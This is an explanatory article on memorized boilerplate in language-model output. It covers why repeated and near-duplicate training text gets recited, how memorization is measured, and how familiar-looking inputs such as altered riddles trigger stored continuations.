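# Memorized boilerplate in model output: why text that resembles training documents triggers recitation, and how to detect it

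## What is memorized boilerplate, and when is it an error?

Memorized boilerplate is standard wording, such as a licence, a subtitle credit or a helpline notice, that a language model stored during training and can reproduce almost word for word. It becomes an error when the model outputs it instead of text based on its input. In a forum thread titled *Hallucinations about "Suicide Prevention Line"??*, a user of the summarization model BART reported that a summary of advice on winning at chess included a suicide helpline's phone number. In *The Sound of Silence* (2025), Healy recounts that the speech recognizer Whisper transcribed silence as a 2017 subtitle credit for the German broadcaster ZDF. In *Finding Memo* (2022), Raunak and Menezes tested a system that translated "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" into German as "Why study in Peru?", omitting "Spanish Courses".

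### Writing one token at a time

All of these systems write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Under greedy decoding it always picks the most probable token. For a translation system, the quantity at step t is

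p(yₜ | x₁, …, x_S, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the x's are the tokens of the source sentence and the y's are the tokens already written. Each new token therefore depends on two kinds of evidence: the input, and the words written so far. A summarizer has an article in place of the source sentence, and a speech recognizer has audio. In a chatbot the prompt and the reply form one running text, but the same division holds.

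Once a model has begun a memorized passage, the words already written strongly influence what it writes next. Suppose it has begun a notice that it saw thousands of times in training, and it gives each further token of the notice a probability of 0.99. The chance that the next thirty tokens all match the notice is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. With a probability of 0.5 per token, the chance is about one in a billion. Recitation is the output of a memorized passage word for word or nearly so, and it occurs when the words already written influence the next token more than the input does.

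Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) tried to measure this balance directly. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* divides the credit for each predicted token among the source tokens and the tokens already written, so that the two groups' shares add up to 1. The source gets all the credit for the first token, since no translated words precede it, and its share falls as the translation grows. When they replaced the opening of a translation with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even if the false opening was a single token. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) similarly reports that inserting a placeholder for an unknown word into the output led the model to largely ignore the source.

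Both experiments tampered with the output, but Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, damaged the source with misspellings, stray capitals or an extra token and let the model generate the translation without interference. One misspelled sentence about American Republicans abroad came out in Chinese as a notice about moderators' right to delete comments. In hallucinated translations like this one, the source's share of influence on the output was slightly higher than in good translations, by about 0.1. But unlike in good translations, that influence came from a few source tokens and hardly changed from one step to the next. So "outweighs" is best read as a statement about content, since a few input tokens can strongly affect the output even when the input's meaning has almost no effect.

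### Boilerplate, templates and near-duplicates

Boilerplate is standard wording repeated with little or no change across many documents, such as the line "This newsletter is for members only; please do not forward it" at the foot of every issue. A template is fixed wording with slots that change from document to document, as in "[Name] Bakery in [town] opens at [hour] every day." A near-duplicate is a text that differs from another in only a small share of its words. For example, "The Elm Street branch closes at 5 p.m. on public holidays" is a near-duplicate of the same sentence with "6 p.m."

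How small the share must be is a matter of convention. A common measure is edit similarity, which is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer text, where edits are the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The Elm Street sentences have eleven words and differ in one, so their similarity is 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) counts two documents as duplicates only if their similarity is above 0.8.

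Templates produce a large share of the near-duplicates on the web. In C4, a filtered collection of web pages widely used for training, Lee and colleagues found flight advertisements that differed only in the airports, months and number of weekly flights. They also found a garbled 61-word sentence of advice on wedding decorations that occurs 61,036 times.

Templates complicate the idea of memorization, because a model that has learned the pattern of a bakery page can complete one that was not in its training data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the training passages that the open Pythia models reproduce exactly by probable cause. It counts a passage as recited if the training data held at least six duplicates of it, and as reconstructed if it follows a simple pattern, such as a rising series of numbers. Recited passages were the majority at every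 model size. The recited prose was mostly web page boilerplate, liturgy, software licences and other legal text.

### Two definitions of memorization

Researchers have no universally accepted definition of memorization (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2024). The two definitions that matter most for boilerplate lead to nearly opposite conclusions about it.

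*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token prefix p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s under greedy decoding when prompted with p. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context. In the paper's experiments, s was 50 tokens long, about 25 words, and Satvaty and colleagues report that most researchers also use 50 tokens for the prefix. Raunak and Menezes adapted the definition for translation, where the model has to process a whole sentence. They count a source sentence as memorized if the model produces the complete stored translation from the first three quarters of the sentence or less.

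Counterfactual memorization compares models instead of matching strings. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that training on S produces, and M is that model's score on x, which is the share of tokens in x it predicts correctly given the true preceding tokens. E is the average over many subsets and training runs. The formula therefore gives the average score on x for models trained with x, minus the average score for models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections, every model on a random quarter of the documents, so roughly 100 models had seen any given text and 300 had not.

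With invented scores from six models per text, the calculation looks like this:

| Text | Scores of models trained with it | Scores of models trained without it | mem(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village paper's report of a burst pipe, printed once | 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 (average 0.90) | 0.33, 0.35, 0.37 (average 0.35) | 0.55 |
| Copyright notice found on 10,000 pages | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 (average 0.97) | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 (average 0.96) | 0.01 |

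The models in the last row predict the copyright notice almost perfectly, and a suitable prefix would very likely extract it. The notice's counterfactual score is still close to zero, because a model trained without one copy trains on thousands of others. The burst pipe report scores high because its details appear in no other document. Extractability therefore identifies repeated and templated text, while the counterfactual measure identifies rare text.

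The real scores follow the same pattern. An old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65. Two articles about stock options, built on the same template, scored 0.036 each, and pages on a school alumni site that differed only in the name of the person and the school scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Among texts with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the score was −0.39. But a low score alone doesn't show that a text has near-duplicates, because badly formatted text also scored low when even the models trained on it predicted it poorly.

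A model may therefore have stored a boilerplate passage even when the passage's counterfactual score is near zero. The useful comparison, described in a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, is with a model trained on everything except the passage and its duplicates. The same post gives an example of the opposite error, in which text is extractable but was not memorized. Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it stood in a training document, and that wording occurs only once in the training data. But a version of the model saved before training had reached the document completed the list too, so the match came from general knowledge of such lists.

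Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) quantify this objection in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of comparable passages from after its training ended. The model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages, but their test put the rate for unseen passages at 1.84%. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A short match is therefore weak evidence of memorization, and the evidence gets much stronger as the match gets longer.

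The revised definition of extractable memorization requires that the model give a passage a higher probability than comparable unseen text ever reaches, and that the passage be nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* met the first condition, but only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Boilerplate that appears in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to extract it, is among the easiest memorized text to extract.

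A stricter proposal would exclude much of this boilerplate from memorization. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, compare the probability of a passage after its own prefix with its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If the two are close, they attribute the passage to common wording. By this test, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an extraction test labels as memorized in the largest OPT and Llama models they examined do not count as memorized. This exclusion makes sense if the concern is leaks of private records, since a phrase that is likely after any input reveals very little. It is poorly suited to studying misplaced boilerplate, because it would exclude a subtitle credit that is fairly probable after almost any input, and such a credit is likely to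 appear where it does not belong.

### Four outputs that can look alike

Stock wording in a model's output may be correct. Someone who asks for the text of a software licence wants every word of it, and a transcript should contain "thanks for watching" if the presenter said it. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of Whisper's stock outputs to delete from transcripts. They left off "thank you", the most frequent one, because people say it so often that deleting it automatically would damage good transcripts.

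Text copied from the input can also match a training document word for word, but such a match is not evidence of what the model has stored. The chess summary, for example, takes whole sentences from the advice it summarizes, which is normal for a summary. When Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, it repeated both sets at equal rates.

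Other text is invented and has no single origin. The chess summary goes on to give the price and print run of a "Chess Handbook" and a phone number for a "Chess Players' Association". These lines are written like a newspaper's information notice, but the details were probably assembled from many sources. Such text can overlap with recitation, since a model can reproduce a stored template and fill its slots with made-up names and numbers.

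The helpline notice in the same summary is fixed wording that the model recited from training, though nothing in the input called for it. Only this last kind of output is memorized boilerplate as an error. It overlaps with hallucination, which is output that the input does not support. The invented phone number is a hallucination but not a recitation. The Peru translation is a recitation, but the English source supports every German word in it, and its fault is that the stored translation stops too soon. When Raunak and Menezes changed "Spanish Courses" to "Summer Courses", the German stayed the same.

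## Why is repeated and near-duplicate text memorized?

During training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. These adjustments are meant to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

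Take the template "[Name] Bakery in [town] opens at [hour] every day", and suppose the training data holds 5,000 pages built on it, for two bakeries in each of 2,500 towns. The word "opens" gets 5,000 adjustments, and all of them push in the same direction. The name of any one town gets two, and the other 4,998 push against it, because the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1. If a word w fills a position on n_w of n pages, the average loss at that position is

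−Σ (n_w / n) log p_w

which is lowest when p_w = n_w / n. For "opens" that is 5,000/5,000, or 1. For any one town it is 2/5,000, or 0.0004, unless something else on the page gives the town away. A real model only approaches these values, but they show why a model can recite a template's fixed wording perfectly and fill the slots with invented names.

Templates probably also train the model to ignore the words that distinguish one page from another. Because "opens at" follows the names of 2,500 different towns, the model lowers its loss by predicting that phrase whatever the town is. This is an inference from how training works, but it fits the Peru example, where changing the name of the courses in the source did not change the translation.

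### Copies, model size and prompt length

Most later measurements build on those of Carlini and colleagues. They tested four GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a model), all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of web pages, books and code. A random sample of the Pile would contain hardly any heavily repeated text, so the researchers sampled by number of copies. For example, they took 1,000 sequences that occur six to eight times and another 1,000 that occur 724 to 861 times. They did this for lengths from 50 to 500 tokens and collected about 500,000 sequences in all. They then prompted each model with all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence.

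The share of extractable sequences followed the same kind of curve for model size, number of copies and prompt length:

share = a + b · log₁₀(x)

where x is the number of parameters, copies or prompt tokens, and a and b are constants that differ between the three. Under such a log-linear relation, multiplying x by ten always adds the same number of percentage points. For model size that number was 19, so doubling a model's size adds about 6 points. For prompt length, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A model can therefore have stored a text that a short prompt doesn't bring out.

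Larger models are also better at guessing text they have never seen, which could explain the effect of size without any memorization. To check this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and the larger GPT-2 models did only slightly better than the smaller ones. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number series, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases.

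These percentages come from a sample chosen to include a lot of repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed only 7% of sequences, even with 950 tokens of context. But the first sample over-represents text like boilerplate. All four models, including the smallest, had memorized sequences from open source licences.

In another of the paper's checks, on sequences with 100 copies, only 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. About half of the recited text therefore came from a different place than the prompt did, as one would expect with templates, where many documents share an opening and then diverge.

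Memorization depends on more than the number of copies. In T5, a family of models that learns by filling in gaps, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were memorized more often than those with 159 to 196, because the less repeated group was mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. T5 also memorized far less overall than GPT-Neo. The 3-billion-parameter T5 exactly completed 3.5% of sequences with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size, although the two tests were not identical.

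### How often a model writes a repeated text unprompted

Prompting a model with text from its training data makes recitation much more likely, but users asking for a summary or a translation rarely supply the first 100 tokens of a helpline notice. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, therefore let models generate text freely and counted how often each 100-character sequence from the training data appeared. The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on one of two web datasets, OpenWebText or C4.

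A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared in model output about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a sequence with one copy. It would appear only ten times as often if output mirrored the training data. If the relation followed a power law throughout, the rate of generation would grow with roughly the cube of the number of copies. The disproportion held across sequence lengths, model sizes and sampling methods. Doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled the output of training text at every level of repetition, so it made recitation more common without changing the skew towards repeated text.

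Kandpal and colleagues leave open why recitation rises faster than the number of copies. It may be partly because small gains in the probability of each token compound over a passage. If extra copies raise that probability from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of getting 25 tokens in a row rises from about 0.4% to 28%, more than 70 times higher.

Models can still reproduce text that occurs only once in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines 1,767 outputs that the open model Comma wrote without a prompt, each containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from its training data. In 40% of these outputs, the first 50 tokens of the longest copied passage occurred at least 100 times in the training data, and in 18% they occurred only once. That 18% is a small share, since most sequences in a large web collection occur only once. But in half of the outputs,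 the whole passage occurred only once, so a model can start with widely repeated wording and continue into text from a single document.

### Copies inserted at random

Text that appears many times on the web also tends to be simpler, more formulaic or more famous than other text, so counting natural copies can't fully separate the effect of repetition from these differences. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, separated them by inserting texts into the training data. They trained pairs of same-sized models, with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They chose at random how many times to insert each text: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256.

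More copies again led to more memorization, and the larger model memorized text after fewer copies. The threshold depended on the test. For Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model had a measurably lower loss after four copies, but a test for verbatim reproduction showed a difference only after 16.

The size of the rest of the training data mattered too. When the researchers put the same insertions into 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly every task. They call this dilution and recommend it for protecting sensitive data. Dilution should help much less with boilerplate. If a developer collects five times as many web pages, a private record's share of the data shrinks, but a copyright notice or subtitle credit probably appears more often too, so its share stays about the same.

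Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. A model trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, while a model trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. A model can forget a text without further copies, but boilerplate is spread throughout a shuffled web collection, so training keeps reinforcing it until the end.

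*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) found a much weaker effect for copies that occur naturally in training data. The study used a search index to count exactly how often sentences from six classic novels occur in the training data of two model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. It then tested whether, for each sentence, the model with more copies in its training data had the lower loss. This comparison cancels most differences between sentences, because both models are scored on the same sentence. Among 747 sentences, the correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter pair, where −1 would be a perfect relation. A test based on loss alone was no better at recognizing sentences with hundreds of copies than sentences with fewer than ten. It worked well only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.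 Those lines are common in both families' training data, so comparing the models can't separate the effect of copies from the effect of fame.

This result conflicts with the GPT-Neo results less than it seems to. Pythia and GPT-Neo were both trained on the Pile, so the training data can't account for the gap. But Nik Khah scored sentences of 10 to 16 words, whereas Carlini and colleagues first gave the model up to 450 tokens of the original text, and models reproduce much more memorized text when given more context. Nik Khah's counts also miss copies with different punctuation or line breaks. The result is a good reason not to treat a given number of copies as a threshold for memorization, and it suggests that the number of exact copies is an incomplete measure of exposure.

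### How much a near-duplicate counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much the inexact copies add to memorization. They were originally interested in copyright traps, unique sequences that an author hides in a text to find out later whether a model trained on it. A trap needs many copies to work, but developers often remove exact copies from training data, so the researchers tested whether slightly different copies would work too.

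The researchers used another language model to write 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens each, and planted each sequence in a different public-domain book. Each book contained the original sequence and nine altered versions, each made by swapping a fixed number of tokens for other plausible ones. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of texts. The model went through the 100 books once.

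To test what CroissantLLM had retained, the researchers compared the 100 original sequences with 100 new ones of the same kind that it had not trained on. Each sequence's score was CroissantLLM's loss on it divided by the loss of a different model that had not trained on the books. Dividing the losses corrects for some sequences being easier to predict than others. A low score suggests that CroissantLLM trained on the sequence.

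The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well such scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted sequence looks more familiar than a randomly chosen new one. Three planted and three new sequences can form nine pairs of one planted and one new sequence. If the planted sequence looks more familiar (has the lower score) in eight of them, the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

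| Tokens replaced in each altered version | AUC | Longest run of tokens shared by two versions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ten exact copies) | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 91 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 |
| No altered versions (one copy) | 0.59 | – |

The original appeared in the training data only once, so the AUC would have been 0.59 in every row if the altered versions had contributed nothing. Nine versions with four tokens replaced in each raised the AUC almost as much as nine exact copies. Versions with 32 tokens replaced still raised it, although any two of them typically shared no more than about 14 tokens in a row. The model had evidently combined overlapping fragments from different versions, which is why Shilov and colleagues call the effect mosaic memory.

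Because near-duplicates also contribute to memorization, the results of Carlini and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues, who counted exact copies, may overstate the effect of those copies. In a sample of sequences that occur between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile, almost 30% had at least one near-duplicate with four or fewer tokens changed, and 10% had more near-duplicates than exact copies. A sequence counted as having 32 copies may therefore have had 64 when near-duplicates are included.

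In a larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (*Nature Communications*, January 2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. They expressed how much a near-duplicate adds to memorization as a fraction of what an exact copy adds, written ρ. They first measured the AUC for one exact copy, two exact copies and so on. If an original and nine altered versions then give the same AUC as seven exact copies, the original counts as one copy and the nine altered versions together count as the other six, so ρ is 6/9, or about 0.67.

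With 10 of 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65, depending on the model, and with half replaced, it was still between 0.13 and 0.19. The highest values, around 0.8, came from near-duplicates that kept longer stretches intact. When the researchers cut a sequence into 20-token blocks and put one random token between the blocks, ρ was 0.83, and with ten random tokens in each gap, it was still 0.70. When they scattered the same blocks separately through the training data, ρ was only 0.48, which shows that the model had learned to connect the blocks across the interruptions.

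A sequence like this is laid out much like a template. The researchers suspect that the model learns to give the inserted tokens little weight, but they did not test this. Changing the order of the blocks lowered ρ more than inserting tokens did. Reversing the order of 10% of token pairs brought ρ down to about 0.53, so a template whose parts stay in the same order should be easier to memorize than one whose parts move around.

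Near-duplicates are also more numerous than exact copies. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each occur about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a web dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. Each sequence had around 4,000 near-duplicates that differed by at most 14 edits, and more than 20,000 that differed by at most 50. Even if each of the closest 4,000 counted as only 0.6 of an exact copy, together they would add the equivalent of 2,400 copies to the original 1,000. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow nearly the same template but differ in the commune's name and a few facts.

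Near-duplicates can even cause a detector to flag a text as training data when the model never saw that exact text. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on news articles that often exist in several slightly different versions. They set a detector to wrongly flag only 1% of articles absent from training, but it flagged 99.7% of absent articles when another version had been present. Exact wording still left some trace, but the detector could not use it to tell versions apart. It follows that a model may recite a version of a boilerplate notice that differs slightly from every copy in its training data.

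### Wording or meaning?

Near-duplicates share both words and meaning, and either could cause the effect. The 2024 experiment suggested that meaning plays a role, because swapping in words that fitted the sentence gave a higher AUC than swapping in random ones. The 2026 study measured the difference and found it was small. With 10 tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 for plausible replacements and 0.54 for random ones. Replacing 15 tokens with plausible words lowered ρ to 0.52, so changing five more tokens reduced it slightly more than making all ten replacements random.

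Results for paraphrases also suggest that shared wording matters more than shared meaning. Shilov and colleagues had three language models reword the planted sequences, and ρ was 0.13, 0.21 and 0.34. It rose with the number of four-token runs the paraphrases shared with the original, which averaged about 8, 16 and 29. A version with 15 random replacements that destroyed the meaning had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases.

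Liu and colleagues got a similar result with news. A simple loss-based test, set to allow 5% false alarms, flagged 88% of articles that were not in the training data but had near-duplicates there. It flagged only 10% when the training data contained paraphrases instead. But paraphrases had more effect after heavier fine-tuning, so the dominance of wording is not a fixed property of language models.

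It may also depend on size. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, looked at the adjustments that a text would make to a model's weights. They took 1,000 web documents and made altered versions of each, some with scrambled capitals or missing words and others translated into Chinese, French or German. For each pair they computed the cosine similarity of the two adjustments, g and g′:

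sim = (g · g′) / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

The similarity between two documents' adjustments to a model's weights is 1 if the adjustments point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. In small models, a document and its translation were often no more similar by this measure than two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, a document and its translation adjusted the weights in increasingly similar directions, so texts with the same meaning act more like duplicates as models improve.

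For small models, this agrees with the finding on wording. The models in the mosaic memory study had at most about 3 billion parameters and received the planted texts in continued training. Shilov and colleagues say that larger models trained from scratch might give more weight to meaning. For large models, the two findings are in tension, but the studies measure different things. Kazdan and colleagues measured the direction of training adjustments and did not test whether a model recites anything. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters, which were too small to recognize texts with the same meaning, so they used exact repeats instead. A German translation of a helpline notice can strengthen what a model has learned about the helpline without making the English sentence "Call this number in confidence" any more probable than other wordings.

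The Hubble models offer some evidence for this distinction. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on several rewordings of each inserted biography instead of exact copies. With many insertions per biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on rewordings was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone than the one trained on exact copies. However, models trained on reworded test questions could not answer the original questions.

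Repeated wording, rather than repeated meaning, is therefore still the better-supported cause when a model outputs a notice word for word. If meaning matters more in larger models, some of their misplaced boilerplate may be harder to recognize, such as a helpline notice with familiar content but wording that matches no training document.

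## Why does a familiar-looking input set off recitation?

A model can continue a familiar-looking input by writing what the input requires or by carrying on as a training document did. Both usually produce the same text, but the results differ when the input departs from the document in a detail that should change what follows.

### A worked example

The calculation below illustrates how a model can recite a stored document even when the prompt differs from it, but it does not describe the network's internals. Suppose thousands of training pages contain this notice from a library: "Our Elm Street branch will close at noon on public holidays. Afternoon visitors should use Mill Lane." A user gives a model the first sentence with "midnight" in place of "noon" and asks for the rest of the notice. The stored second sentence is now wrong, because Elm Street is open all afternoon.

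Treat the next token as coming from one of two sources, "recite document D" (the library's notice) or "write from the input". The odds of recitation are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. They start at one in a million, since the notice is one text among a vast number. For simplicity, count each word as one token. Suppose a word that matches the notice has a probability of 0.9 if the text is D and 0.1 if it isn't, so that each match multiplies the odds by 9. "Midnight" has a probability of 0.001 if the text is D, because a few near-duplicates give a different hour, and 0.1 if it isn't. It therefore divides the odds by 100. After m matching words and c changed ones,

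odds = 10⁻⁶ × 9ᵐ / 100ᶜ

| Words read | Effect on the odds | Odds of recitation | Probability of recitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Our Elm Street branch will close at | × 9⁷ | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| midnight | ÷ 100 | 1 to 21 | 4.6% |
| on public holidays | × 9³ | 35 to 1 | 97% |

Just after "midnight", the model would almost certainly write from the input. After three more words that match the memorized text, it recites that text instead, even though those words have no bearing on where to go in the afternoon. Only "midnight" matters for the next sentence, but the ten matching words outweigh it because the model wrongly treats evidence about which document this is as evidence about what should come next.

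With these numbers, one changed word cancels about 2.1 matching ones, so the odds keep rising with the length of the input as long as fewer than about a third of its words differ from the document. If a notice has ten times as many copies in the training data, and its starting odds are ten times higher, it needs about one fewer matching word to reach the same odds. If the hour varies from page to page, as in a template, "midnight" is very weak evidence against D. If it only halves the odds, they end at about 1,700 to 1.

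Recited words also count as matches, so recitation reinforces itself. Once the model has written "Afternoon visitors should", the odds rise from 35 to 1 to about 25,000 to 1. However, the fixed factor of 9 is unrealistic. The word "holidays" is likely after "public" whether or not the text is D, so in practice it would count for much less than "Elm".

### How close does the input have to be?

If this explanation is roughly right, prompts closer to the training data should produce more recitation. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested three open models with five kinds of prompt and searched each model's training data for every output it produced. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further, mostly on Dynaword, a Danish collection.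 OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Dolma 3, which comes mostly from the web.

The everyday sentences came from Tatoeba, a collection of sentences written by volunteers. The sentences close to the training domains came from similar sources that the model had not trained on, such as newly written Wikipedia articles. The researchers removed any sentence that occurred whole in the training data. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of the 2,000 everyday sentences, which gives an idea of how much ordinary language a large web collection contains.

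The table gives the share of outputs that contain at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, not counting text that repeats one phrase in a loop. Each figure comes from about 10,000 outputs.

| Prompt | Comma | DFM Decoder, matches in Common Pile | DFM Decoder, matches in Dynaword | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence close to the training domains | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
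| First 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| One common word, such as "The" | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |

The first three rows follow the expected order in every column. Sentences close to the training domains led to long matches two to seven times as often as everyday sentences, although they were only slightly closer to the training data by a standard measure of similarity. Real document openings raised the rate by another factor of roughly four to eight.

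These rates are for a single output, so repeating a prompt raises the chance of seeing recitation at least once. Over ten outputs per prompt, 3.3–7.2% of everyday sentences produced at least one long match, compared with 10.7–16.2% of sentences close to the training domains and 21.1–35.9% of document openings.

The high rates without a prompt fit the example. With no input, only the starting odds matter, and those favour whatever is most common in training. For OLMo 3 that was largely code. About 82% of its unprompted outputs looked like code, and among the rest the rate of long matches was 8.7%, compared with 6.3% after document openings. DFM Decoder's rate was only 1.9% because without a prompt it mostly wrote Danish, which has few matches in an English collection.

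Barmina and colleagues also found that, without a prompt, Comma's longest matches were mostly software licences, code and templated pages, while DFM Decoder's were formulaic notices of auctions, rentals and probate from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers. When the prompts were everyday sentences, the longest matches were Bible passages and reading exercises. When they were academic sentences, the matches were often the open-access licence notice that journals print with their articles.

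The licence notices are the most relevant to misplaced boilerplate. An academic sentence can lead into a licence notice without sharing any words with it, presumably because the model had learned that the two appear on the same pages. So a prompt's genre can make a passage more likely, much as matching words do.

The opening of one training document can trigger recitation of another. When given the first 50 tokens of a training document, the models reproduced its next 50 tokens in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches from these prompts came from other documents.

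All three are base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. Barmina and colleagues warn that chat training could raise or lower the rates. The nearest comparison for chat models is *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* by Aerni and colleagues (2025), which Barmina and colleagues summarize. Aerni and colleagues gave chat models ordinary, harmless requests and compared the replies with a 10-terabyte snapshot of the web. Up to 15% of the text was in passages of at least 50 characters that also appear in the snapshot, and code was prominent among the longest matches.

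That 15% is much less alarming than it looks beside the table, because fifty characters is about nine words, and a match that short is weak evidence of memorization. The figure is also a share of text, whereas the table gives shares of outputs. On the other hand, the snapshot only stands in for the models' unknown training data, so it must miss some matches. Models evidently still reproduce text after chat training, but we can't tell from these numbers whether that training makes long recitations more or less common.

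### When one detail changes the answer

The prompts in that experiment had no right answer, so a recited continuation could not be wrong. With an altered riddle, reciting the original's answer is a mistake. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is explained by counting the days.

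They put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, asking for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the answers, and its grades closely matched a person's on the 240 answers that person checked. They also recruited 100 people to answer six questions each.

| | Original riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
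| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8% of their wrong answers there relied on a trick that the question no longer contained. The grading was generous. In a riddle where a cowboy arrived on Sunday and left on Monday, the answer that his horse was called Sunday still counted as correct because it didn't contradict the question.

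To test whether memorization was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail on the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. If a model would otherwise answer correctly half the time, this increase would put its accuracy at 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

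This pattern is what one would expect if a stored answer competes with the input, but the effect is moderate, and how much a model has memorized doesn't fully determine whether it responds to the changed word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet one got about a third of the altered versions right and the other got 86%.

The riddle format alone may also mislead models. A question that ends in "How is that possible?" suggests a puzzle, and Fascendini and colleagues could not determine which features prompted models to search for a trick. An answer such as "the horse is called Friday" is not always strictly recitation, because the model may reword a memorized solution.

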